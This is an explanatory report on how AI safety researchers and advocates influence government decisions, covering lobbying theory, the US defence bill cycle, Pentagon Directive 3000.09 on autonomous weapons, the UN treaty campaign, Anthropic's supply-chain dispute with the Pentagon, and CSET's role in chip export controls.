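# How AI safety researchers influence government and defence decisions

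## How outside experts reach officials, and how influence is judged

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, whether by accident, misuse or loss of human control, and how to prevent it. Some work in universities and non-profit organisations, others in AI companies. In recent years a growing number have tried to influence government decisions about AI. They have taken government jobs, advised officials in private, tested AI models for public agencies, drafted rules, briefed legislators and campaigned in the press. The decisions include safety rules for the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), export controls on AI chips, and military policy on autonomous weapons and nuclear command.

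It is hard to tell whether any of this changes decisions, because governments act for many reasons at once and much of the contact is private. Political scientists have faced the same difficulty for decades in studying the influence of farmers, doctors and manufacturers, and much of what they learned applies to AI researchers too.

### Who decides, and how experts reach them

In the United States, the president can direct federal agencies by executive order, a written instruction that a later president can revoke. Agencies write the detailed rules, such as the Commerce Department's controls on chip exports. Congress passes laws, and the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) sets its own policy on weapons and purchases within those laws.

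In other countries, different people make the decisions. Charbel, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), compared several countries in a 2026 essay on the internet forum LessWrong. In Britain, prime ministers come from Parliament, and backbench members can force a government to act. In France, the president's and ministers' staff dominate AI policy, and Charbel estimates that two or three people matter there. The European Parliament was decisive in passing the EU's AI Act, but the Act's effect now depends on enforcement by the European Commission's AI Office. The Act does not cover military uses. In all these systems, ministers and legislators seldom write the text themselves, so an expert who wants to change a sentence usually needs to reach the staff who do.

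A government post puts an expert closest to a decision. An official responsible for a draft can change it without requesting a meeting, and knows when it will be finalised. Secondees, who work in government temporarily while still employed by a university or non-profit, have much the same view of the draft, as do fellows paid by a charity. However, secondees and fellows rarely have the authority to settle a disputed point.

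Private advisers are further removed from officials' work. They answer questions, send short notes and comment on whatever drafts an official shows them, so they know only as much about timing as that official tells them. According to Charbel, advisers earn the role slowly. They help with whatever the official is working on that month, and some months later the official calls with a question about AI risk.

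Testing models for government is a more technical route. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI) employ researchers to do this, and outside organisations also run tests. Officials get facts they could not produce themselves, but a tester may hand over the results and never learn which decision they informed. Testimony and briefings give an expert perhaps an hour with legislators. The expert can tell from the invitation that the subject is under active consideration, but not what the draft contains. Public campaigns do not require access, meaning the ability to reach the people who make or draft a decision and be heard by them. Campaigners work through open letters, polls and the press, and usually know only what newspapers report about timing.

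### Insiders and outsiders

The British political scientist Wyn Grant introduced the usual terms for this range, "insider" and "outsider" groups, in a 1978 working paper. Government regularly consults insider groups. Outsider groups lack that standing and, according to tutor2u's student guide *Outsider pressure group* (2021), have to win over public opinion instead. Some outsider groups are potential insiders that need only acceptance, while others would never want insider status.

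Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin (1994), in *Interest Groups and Public Policy*, objected that Grant's terms conflate a group's strategy, which it chooses, with its status, which the government largely grants. A group can behave like an insider, sending polite submissions with technical annexes, and still get no reply from the ministry. Being consulted also differs from bargaining and negotiating, a distinction Maloney and colleagues drew. A ministry may consult hundreds of organisations but negotiate with only five. Maloney and colleagues found that relatively few groups have privileged status, while many more have less influential positions.

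Grant revisited the criticisms in *Pressure Politics* (2004) and kept the distinction between insiders and outsiders, but conceded that changes in British politics had exposed it to new criticisms. In *Pressure Groups* (2005), he examined the argument that outsiders can set the agenda, and the growing cooperation between the National Farmers' Union, an established insider, and the protest group Farmers for Action. If insiders and outsiders in the same trade work together, classifying organisations as one or the other leaves out much of what they do.

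For AI policy, it is more useful to classify people by their position on a particular decision. An insider works on it from a government post or as a private adviser whom officials consult. An outsider presses for it without such a post or relationship, through lobbying, the press or public campaigns. The same person can be an insider on a testing agreement and an outsider on a weapons directive. Even on a single decision, people fall along a spectrum. Charbel puts staff of a government AI institute at one end, then organisations that deal only with institutions, then groups that campaign in public for a particular policy. Charbel adds that inside work need not be secret, since a briefing to a member of parliament is both fairly close to the institution and fairly visible.

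### Windows and allies

Even a well-placed contact achieves little at the wrong time. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), studied health and transport policy in Washington and described three largely independent streams: the problems officials are worried about, the proposals specialists are refining, and politics, which includes elections, public mood and changes of government. A policy window is the short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a decision can pass. Advocates can rarely open a window themselves, but they can have a proposal ready when one opens. Some windows open unexpectedly after a disaster, while others open on a schedule, as with an annual budget or a law about to expire.

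Kingdon's account also offers another explanation for many apparent successes. If several organisations had workable proposals ready when the policy window opened, the organisation whose text officials used may have made little difference to whether they acted.

A second body of work examines what lobbyists do once they have access to legislators. Studies since the 1960s have found that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which looks like a waste of effort if the aim is to change minds or buy votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that it makes sense because legislators care about many issues and have too few staff hours for any of them. By supplying research, drafting and information about how legislators will vote, a lobbyist helps sympathetic legislators do more of what they already wanted to do.

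Invented numbers can illustrate Hall and Deardorff's model. Suppose an office has 100 hours and spends 20 on AI and 80 on everything else. A lobbyist gives it a finished speech on AI that would have taken 10 hours to write. The office now has the equivalent of 110 hours, and if its priorities stay the same, it will divide them in the same proportion, with 22 for AI and 88 for the rest. So 8 of the 10 hours saved go to other issues. If the lobbyist instead offers an hour of help for every hour the office puts into AI, the office's 20 hours produce 40 hours' worth of work, and it has a reason to move more of its own time to AI. Hall and Deardorff think this second arrangement, a matching grant, is closer to real lobbying, since a lobbyist can draft an amendment but only a member can offer it.

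Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, seldom lobby the undecided and avoid opponents. They expect lobbyists to favour committee leaders, who have more staff and more control of the agenda. They also expect legislators to give access to like-minded public-interest groups that have neither money nor votes to offer, as is the case for most AI safety organisations. Hall and Miler extended the idea to legislators who challenge an agency's decisions, which also takes time their offices don't have. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, but think the conditions for it are uncommon.

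### One year of the US defence bill

Timing knowledge means knowing, before the public does, when officials are drafting a decision, who holds the draft and when it closes to changes. The National Defense Authorization Act shows why this matters. This US law sets defence policy and authorises military spending. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members attach measures to it that would stall on their own. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that most of the AI legislation Congress has passed since late 2022 has gone through this bill.

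The cycle starts around the first Monday in February, when the president sends Congress a budget request, often with policy proposals attached, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). In *The National Defense Authorization Act*, Thornberry (2021), a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, writes that committee members and their professional staff also gather ideas for provisions from hearings, visits, meetings, briefings and issues left unresolved the previous year. This is an outsider's best chance of the year to propose a provision, because there is no draft text yet to defend and a staffer who likes a suggested paragraph can use it in full.

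The House committee's draft of the bill is out by late spring. For fiscal year 2027, the committee published it on 26 May 2026 and scheduled the markup, the session at which members debate and amend the draft, for nine days later, on 4 June, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. An outsider could still draft an amendment in that time and find a member to offer it, but this is hard in practice. Thornberry counts 300 to 400 amendments at this stage in a typical year. Staff agree the wording of most of them beforehand, and members debate only 40 or 50. An amendment that touches another committee's territory needs a written waiver from that committee, and one that adds spending needs a matching cut. Someone who had been talking to the staff since March could have arranged all this before the text came out.

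Much of the first draft stays in the bill. For example, the May draft's requirement that the Pentagon set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities was still there when the House passed the bill on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

The Senate Armed Services Committee considers its version of the annual defence bill in private and does not usually introduce the text before voting on it. An outsider with no contact on the committee therefore sees the draft only after the vote. The committee approved its FY 2027 version on 12 June after a week of private sessions, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

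Floor debate is the last open stage. Any House member can file an amendment, and the House Rules Committee decides which ones the House will consider. Thornberry reports that members filed 752 amendments to the fiscal year 2021 bill and the committee allowed 407. Senators can normally offer amendments on the floor too, but in 2026 a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, so anyone who had been saving an amendment for the Senate floor had to find another way to get it into the bill. That same week, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move to add three measures restricting China's access to chip technology to the bill.

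After that, the text is negotiated in private. Staff of the two committees began merging the House and Senate versions in September and planned to leave the hardest points to the "Big Four", the chairs and senior minority members of both committees, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The three chip measures survived this stage. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. By then, one clause had been softened from a flat ban on servicing certain chipmaking machines in China to a requirement to get US permission. To press for a change like that in November, a lobbyist had to know that the clause was still open and whose consent it needed.

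By the time the final text appears, it is nearly too late to change it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, the negotiated text appeared on 8 December 2025, the House passed it on 10 December and the president signed it on 18 December. When the two chambers use a formal conference committee, their rules forbid amending its report.

Outsiders still win late in the legislative process, mostly by keeping provisions out. In 2025 the Senate passed the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first call on advanced chips, as part of its defence bill. Microsoft and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the act and the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Eastland writes that Nvidia, with White House backing, then led the lobbying that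 got it removed from the final package. That same winter House leaders left out a proposal to override state AI laws. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, described a backlash against the proposal from state lawmakers, parents, unions and faith leaders. That is a campaigner's account of its own side's victory, but the pattern is plausible, because adding a provision in December requires everyone's consent and a single influential objector can block it.

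Proposed text that does not become law can still influence an agency if it appears in the report a committee publishes alongside its bill. These reports can tell an official to do something by a set date. Another Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* explains that such instructions are not legally binding, but that agencies generally treat them as a mandate from Congress.

### Access, adoption and influence

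A meeting shows that someone had access to officials. A matching sentence in the law shows adoption, meaning that officials used the adviser's wording or something very like it. Neither establishes influence, which is the difference a person or organisation made to a decision, compared with what would have happened without them. For example, the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA* lists provisions of the 2025 defence law that the think tank had focused on during the year. The list shows that Congress enacted things the institute wanted, but not how many of them Congress would have enacted anyway.

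A hypothetical measure has a 60% chance of passing without a certain adviser and a 70% chance with one. Over 100 such cases with the adviser involved, 70 measures would pass, all containing the adviser's text, but 60 of those would have passed anyway. The adviser made the difference in only one of every seven successes, although the paper trail looks the same in all of them. This calculation covers only whether a measure passes. The adviser may also have improved its content, which should be judged against the wording that would otherwise have been used.

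Observers can also underestimate influence. A public campaign that raises a measure's chances from 5% to 25% has added twice as much as the adviser did, even if officials write the whole text and the measure will probably still fail.

Officials make the problem worse by tending to invite people they already agree with, both for the reasons Hall and Deardorff give and because it is more pleasant. Suppose, again hypothetically, that half of a group of officials favour a measure and have an 80% chance of acting on it, while the other half are unenthusiastic and have a 20% chance. An adviser who supports the measure meets only the first half and changes no one's behaviour. The officials who met the adviser will still have acted four times as often as those who did not. Counting citations in official documents has the same problem. Charbel, who uses such citations as a main measure of CeSIA's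 work, reports an objection from Gabriel Alfour, of the campaign group ControlAI, that officials cite language they already found acceptable.

Advice to a sympathetic official can still matter. An ally with no time to draft an amendment will not file one, so the adviser who drafts it may be the reason it exists. But establishing influence requires evidence that the official would have acted differently without the advice. Dated drafts from before and after the contact are good evidence, especially if the official had settled on another course. Testimony from participants who gain nothing by sharing the credit is also good evidence, as is a similar decision that went differently without an adviser. Experiments that assign meetings at random address the selection problem directly, but few governments would allow one on a major decision.

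## Limits on autonomous weapons: Pentagon drafters, treaty campaigners and a supplier

Since 2011, Pentagon officials, campaigners and an AI company have tried to influence how far a weapon may select and attack targets without a person. The officials have drafted rules, the campaigners have pressed for a treaty at the United Nations, and the company has tried to settle part of the question through the terms on which it sells its models.

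Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it attacks based on sensor data and a stored description of its targets, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. These weapons need not look like robot soldiers, and some do not use AI. A remotely piloted drone whose operator chooses every target is not an autonomous weapon in this sense.

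### Writing the Pentagon's rule

Paul Scharre came to the subject as a soldier. He told TIME that his Army Ranger unit found a roadside bomb in Iraq in 2007, and that a small robot arrived to defuse it instead of a technician in a bomb suit. He worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013, according to Just Security's *Paul Scharre*. He was a policy analyst with a physics degree, not an AI safety researcher in today's sense.

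In a Carnegie Council podcast, Scharre recalled that by around 2009 the military had sent thousands of robots to Iraq and Afghanistan without much of a plan. Pentagon offices were drawing up roadmaps on the assumption that autonomy would increase over time. Some of the robots carried weapons, and people had begun to ask how much autonomy they were comfortable with, but the department had no policy on the question.

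In the spring of 2011, the Pentagon convened a group of officers and civilians to write a policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre led the group, according to *Paul Scharre Bio* (2023), published by the USCC, a congressional commission on China. On 21 November 2012, Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". Human Rights Watch (2013) called it the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons.

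The directive's central sentence has not changed since. A weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when and how it uses force. The text does not define "appropriate", so in practice the directive relies mostly on a distinction between two kinds of weapon. The Department of Defense's current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

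For example, if an operator picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks and a missile steers itself to them, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends a drone to search a valley for any tank of a given model, the drone is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a specific group.

Semi-autonomous weapons go through the ordinary purchasing process. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the military fields them. For development, the three are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment and that the weapon will finish its attack within a set time and area, or else stop or get further input from the operator. They also check the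 testing plans and a preliminary legal review. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and tests must have shown that the weapon and its operators perform as planned.

The main exemption from this review is for autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against equipment, such as incoming missiles, while an operator supervises and can intervene. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

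The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. A machine that finds and kills people on its own can go ahead if the three officials sign. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop". The confusion continued in 2026, when the Pentagon itself told reporters that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator had always been in the loop, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

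Scharre ran the group responsible for the draft for a year and a half before the public knew it existed, which gave him about as much access and knowledge of the timing as anyone can have. This is strong evidence that he shaped the wording. It is less clear whether the Pentagon would have had a policy without him, since the roadmaps had already made the question hard to avoid and another analyst could have led the group. His Just Security biography credits his efforts with producing the department's first policies on autonomy in weapons, but contributors usually supply their own biographies.

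### Did the directive hold weapons back or clear the way?

In *US killer robot policy*, Mark Gubrud of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics critical of such weapons, argues that the directive made matters worse because the military had been holding itself back before 2012. At a meeting in 2003, senior Navy and Pentagon lawyers objected to autonomous weapons and did not expect that they could ever approve one. The services later cancelled several programmes, including small missiles that would have flown around an area searching for tanks or people. In a 2012 report that Carter had commissioned in an earlier post, the Defense Science Board complained of "material obstacles" inside the department to the acceptance of autonomy.

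On this account, the directive removed the obstacles. An engineer who had faced a lawyer's refusal now had a list of conditions to meet and three people to persuade. Contractors could see that the Pentagon was serious. Gubrud also thinks the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is easy to cross. A semi-autonomous weapon may find targets, rank them and decide when to fire without senior approval, as long as an operator selects the targets. Removing the operator might require only a small software change.

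Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the policy at the Pentagon when it came up for revision, gave the official defence in an interview quoted by CSIS, saying the directive "laid out a very responsible approach" to autonomy in weapons. Scharre's recollections of 2009 suggest a fuller defence, which is that autonomy was already on its way and, without a rule, each programme's staff would have decided how much was acceptable. A review at least requires senior officials to put their names to the decision.

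The disagreement depends on how long the old reluctance would have lasted. Gubrud's own evidence suggests it was fragile. He describes budget pressure, fear that enemies would jam the radio links to remotely operated machines, and growing research budgets. An official board was also already trying to get the obstacles removed. The drafters probably replaced a strong but weakening informal barrier with a lower, written one. But writing the procedure down also lets a future government speed it up.

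Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which systems they had reviewed or would review. The public therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon or forced a change to one, which would be the best evidence for the drafters' case.

### Scharre outside government

Scharre left the Pentagon in 2013 and joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, where he is now director of studies. The move let him speak publicly in a way that a serving official cannot. *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons, won a prize and made Bill Gates's list of the year's best books. He also took part in the UN discussions, where his account of the American policy carried weight because he had led its drafting.

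It is doubtful that Scharre kept any influence over the directive's text, though he had an opportunity to. A Pentagon spokesman had told Gubrud that directives of this kind routinely expire after ten years, so a new version was due around 2022. The official responsible was Horowitz, a political scientist who had written a 2015 CNAS paper with Scharre on human control of weapons, so Scharre could have contacted him if he wanted to be heard.

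But Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) reads like the work of an expert outsider. The line-by-line commentary appeared twelve days after the new directive took effect. When Scharre explains why officials rewrote a passage, he writes "presumably", or infers from the number of clarifications that people in the department must have been asking for guidance. He may have been discreet about private conversations, but there is no public sign that he changed any of the directive's wording.

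The revision was modest. It grew from 15 pages to 24 without adding major new limits on development, according to Breaking Defense. Scharre picks out several changes that matter. Some of them tightened the rules:

- Weapons must now stay within a geographic area as well as a time limit.
- A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or setting triggers a new review.
- Purchasing officials must record whether each weapon needs review, which nobody had previously had to do.

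Other changes loosened the limits. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons would work as expected, and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they would. The Pentagon can now put a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed ship without senior approval, which the 2012 version did not allow. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the result an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security problems.

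The phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment remained. Scharre thinks changing it would have been very significant, because American diplomats had built their position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons around it. A small group had written the phrase in 2012, and it had become the US government's answer to campaigners who wanted a treaty.

### The campaign for a treaty

The campaign began on 19 November 2012, two days before Carter's directive came out, when Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page case for banning fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. Human Rights Watch (2013) summarised the report as arguing that such weapons would be unlikely to meet the main requirements of the laws of war in usual battlefield conditions, and that it would be unclear whom a court could hold responsible for unlawful killings.

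The report came too late to affect the text, because the Pentagon's group was already a year and a half into its work. Human Rights Watch at first saw the directive as a partial victory. According to Stop Killer Robots' *New US policy*, the organisation described it as in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon spokesman whom Gubrud consulted called it "not a moratorium on anything". By April 2013 Human Rights Watch was warning that without global rules the United States might not stick to its policy if other countries began to develop the weapons.

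Early that year, Human Rights Watch and other groups had founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (Human Rights Watch, 2019). Before the end of 2013, governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The timing suggests that the campaign helped cause the agreement, but its effect is hard to separate from that of Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator who had called on countries that spring to halt development of the weapons.

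AI researchers joined in large numbers in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, released an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" and predicted that they would become cheap and common, like Kalashnikov rifles. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In 2017 the founders of more than 100 robotics and AI companies wrote to the governments meeting in Geneva. Signers of a 2018 pledge went further and promised not to help build lethal autonomous weapons.

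The letters showed diplomats that the people who understood the technology thought the danger was near. That was useful when governments could still dismiss the subject as science fiction, but it did not give the signers any part in the decision. Campaigners can attend and speak at the Geneva meetings but cannot vote. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single government can block what all the others want.

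The campaign's supporters therefore also went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed one on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The vote was 161 to 3 in 2024, with 13 abstentions, and 156 to 5 in 2025, with 8 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to an International Committee of the Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

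Campaigners have had a large majority since the first vote, but it has not grown, although the later text is more demanding. Assembly resolutions are not binding. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the convention's review conference that November was the last realistic chance to start one. Government experts had agreed on the elements of possible rules but had not decided whether these would be legally binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal treaty negotiations, and about 100 wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

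InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported that diplomats blamed Russian objections over procedure for the cancellation of some formal sessions that week, and that negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words. They finished after four in the morning on 21 November. The experts' group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. One diplomat from a country that wants new law called the outcome disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

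Some observers and former officers now want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no state would have a veto. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions took that route when the same forum stalled. They got treaties, but the United States and Russia joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers might still stigmatise the weapons and bind many armies, but it would leave out several of the countries most likely to use them. In *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, published in Harvard International Review, Scharre says the important question is whether the United States, Russia and China can agree on any constraints at all.

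Over thirteen years, the campaign has kept autonomous weapons on the agenda of most of the world's governments, which probably would not have taken up the issue so early without it. But it has not yet produced a rule that stops any weapon, and there is little sign that it influenced the Pentagon, whose 2023 revision kept the language campaigners had spent a decade opposing.

### A supplier's two refusals

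Unlike Scharre and the campaigners, the AI company Anthropic had a product the military was already using. Former OpenAI researchers worried about safety had founded the company. In late 2024 it arranged with Amazon and the defence software company Palantir to offer its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies. It became the first frontier AI company with models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

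The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, according to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A $200 million contract followed in July. In September the two sides began talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools, UA.News reported in *Anthropic seeks rehearing in Pentagon supply chain risk case*. That month the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses".

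Anthropic said it had given up every restriction except those against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, which left open the possibility that Anthropic might allow this use later.

The Pentagon's objection was partly about who should decide. The department told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". It has a reasonable argument, because elected governments and their officers, unlike a company's executives, answer for military decisions. But a supplier can normally decline work, and the maker of a model may know better than its customer where the model fails.

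On 27 February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". Officials normally reserve this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

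Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She found that openly enforcing the terms of a contract did not fit that description. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by trying to make an example of it.

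The other statute is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that this wording covers Anthropic's conduct, because the company trains its restrictions into the model. According to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought that motives did not matter under this law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

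Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not yet decided.

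Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. He described Anthropic's restrictions more broadly than the company does, as a refusal to allow battlefield management or weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Asked whether the Pentagon was still using Claude, he ruled out "war activities" and the other uses the company refuses.

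### What the rivals accepted

Anthropic's limits worked for about a year, while the private company's usage policy applied to military users on classified networks. The treaty campaign imposed no binding restrictions on those users during that time. The Pentagon also found Claude hard to give up, and used it to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to the same CNBC reporting.

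But a supplier's refusal constrains a buyer less when the buyer has alternatives, and the military had several. Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to let the military use its models on classified systems for any lawful purpose. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems within hours of the president's announcement about Anthropic.

OpenAI said its agreement contained limits much like Anthropic's, and published some of the text. Under the published terms, the Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would supply the models only through the cloud, which it thought would keep them out of weapons that must work without a connection.

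The agreement's clause about weapons refers to Directive 3000.09. The directive requires human judgment at "appropriate levels" and senior approval for certain weapons, but it does not require a person to approve each strike. If three officials approve a weapon that selects its own targets, the contract's wording seems to give OpenAI little ground to object. Anthropic had tried to set its own limit, whereas OpenAI accepted the government's, which the government can change.

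As far as the public record shows, Anthropic did not change Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, but it did force the department to argue its position in court. This attempt at influence is better documented than most, because filings and rulings show what each side asked for, when, and how the other side replied. The September ruling may also make the next refusal harder. If it stands, the Pentagon can treat restrictions that a company builds into a model as a security risk, however openly the company discloses them. Companies that have more at stake in defence contracts than Anthropic will take that into account. Anthropic could afford the fight, since it went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion.

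### The directive under revision

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, on which OpenAI's clause depends, within 90 days and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. According to a press release from Senator Ruben Gallego's office, part of the aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

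A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to ask Hegseth how the department would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. An article in Just Security argued for tighter definitions instead of an overhaul. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

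The Pentagon has made other decisions without waiting for it. In April the military approved new targeting principles without announcing them. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried Bloomberg's reporting, the principles describe future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and suggest that US forces may need "completely autonomous systems" to keep up with an enemy. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. According to the memo, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already had if Congress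 did not pass the necessary legislation.

Even a rule that stays in force needs staff to apply it. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Four of the ten officials it surveyed said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of the ten posts it was allowed. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo rather than Directive 3000.09, but they grew out of the department's ethical principles, which the directive requires AI in weapons to follow.

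Scharre's text has lasted fourteen years, under presidents of both parties, although any deputy secretary could have replaced it. The people rewriting it have the access Scharre once had and have been told to speed things up. Outsiders are better placed than in 2012 in one respect, because they know that a rewrite is under way and that another review should follow each year, but the companies that sell drones know this too.

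## Chip export controls in 2022: researchers who became officials

Several of the people behind the American limits on selling AI chips to China began as researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where they argued for export restrictions. In 2021 they joined the White House and pushed for what became the Commerce Department's rule of 7 October 2022. Paul Scharre, by contrast, joined a think tank after helping write a policy as an official.

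Jason Matheny was CSET's founding director. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. CSET argued for chip controls mostly because of Chinese military power and surveillance, and less because of the safety of advanced AI.

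### The machines China could not make

A chip's speed and running cost depend largely on the size of its transistors, which the industry gives in nanometres (nm). In 2020 the best factories worked at 5 nm, while China's leading chipmaker had just begun small-scale production at 14 nm. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, pointed out that China needed foreign machines even at 14 nm. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan had over 90% of the world market for chipmaking tools, and China had about 2%. Only the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon sold machines that could print circuits at 90 nm or below in large volumes.

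Those three governments could therefore keep China from making advanced chips by refusing to license the machines. They already required licences for equipment that could print at 45 nm or smaller, but usually granted them. Khan and Flynn estimated that refusing them would eventually cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity, weighted by quality, from 3% to 0.2%. They wanted the democracies to keep selling China the chips themselves, because Chinese companies would have less reason to develop their own if they could still buy foreign chips for peaceful purposes. The democracies could still refuse to sell chips to China's army and surveillance agencies.

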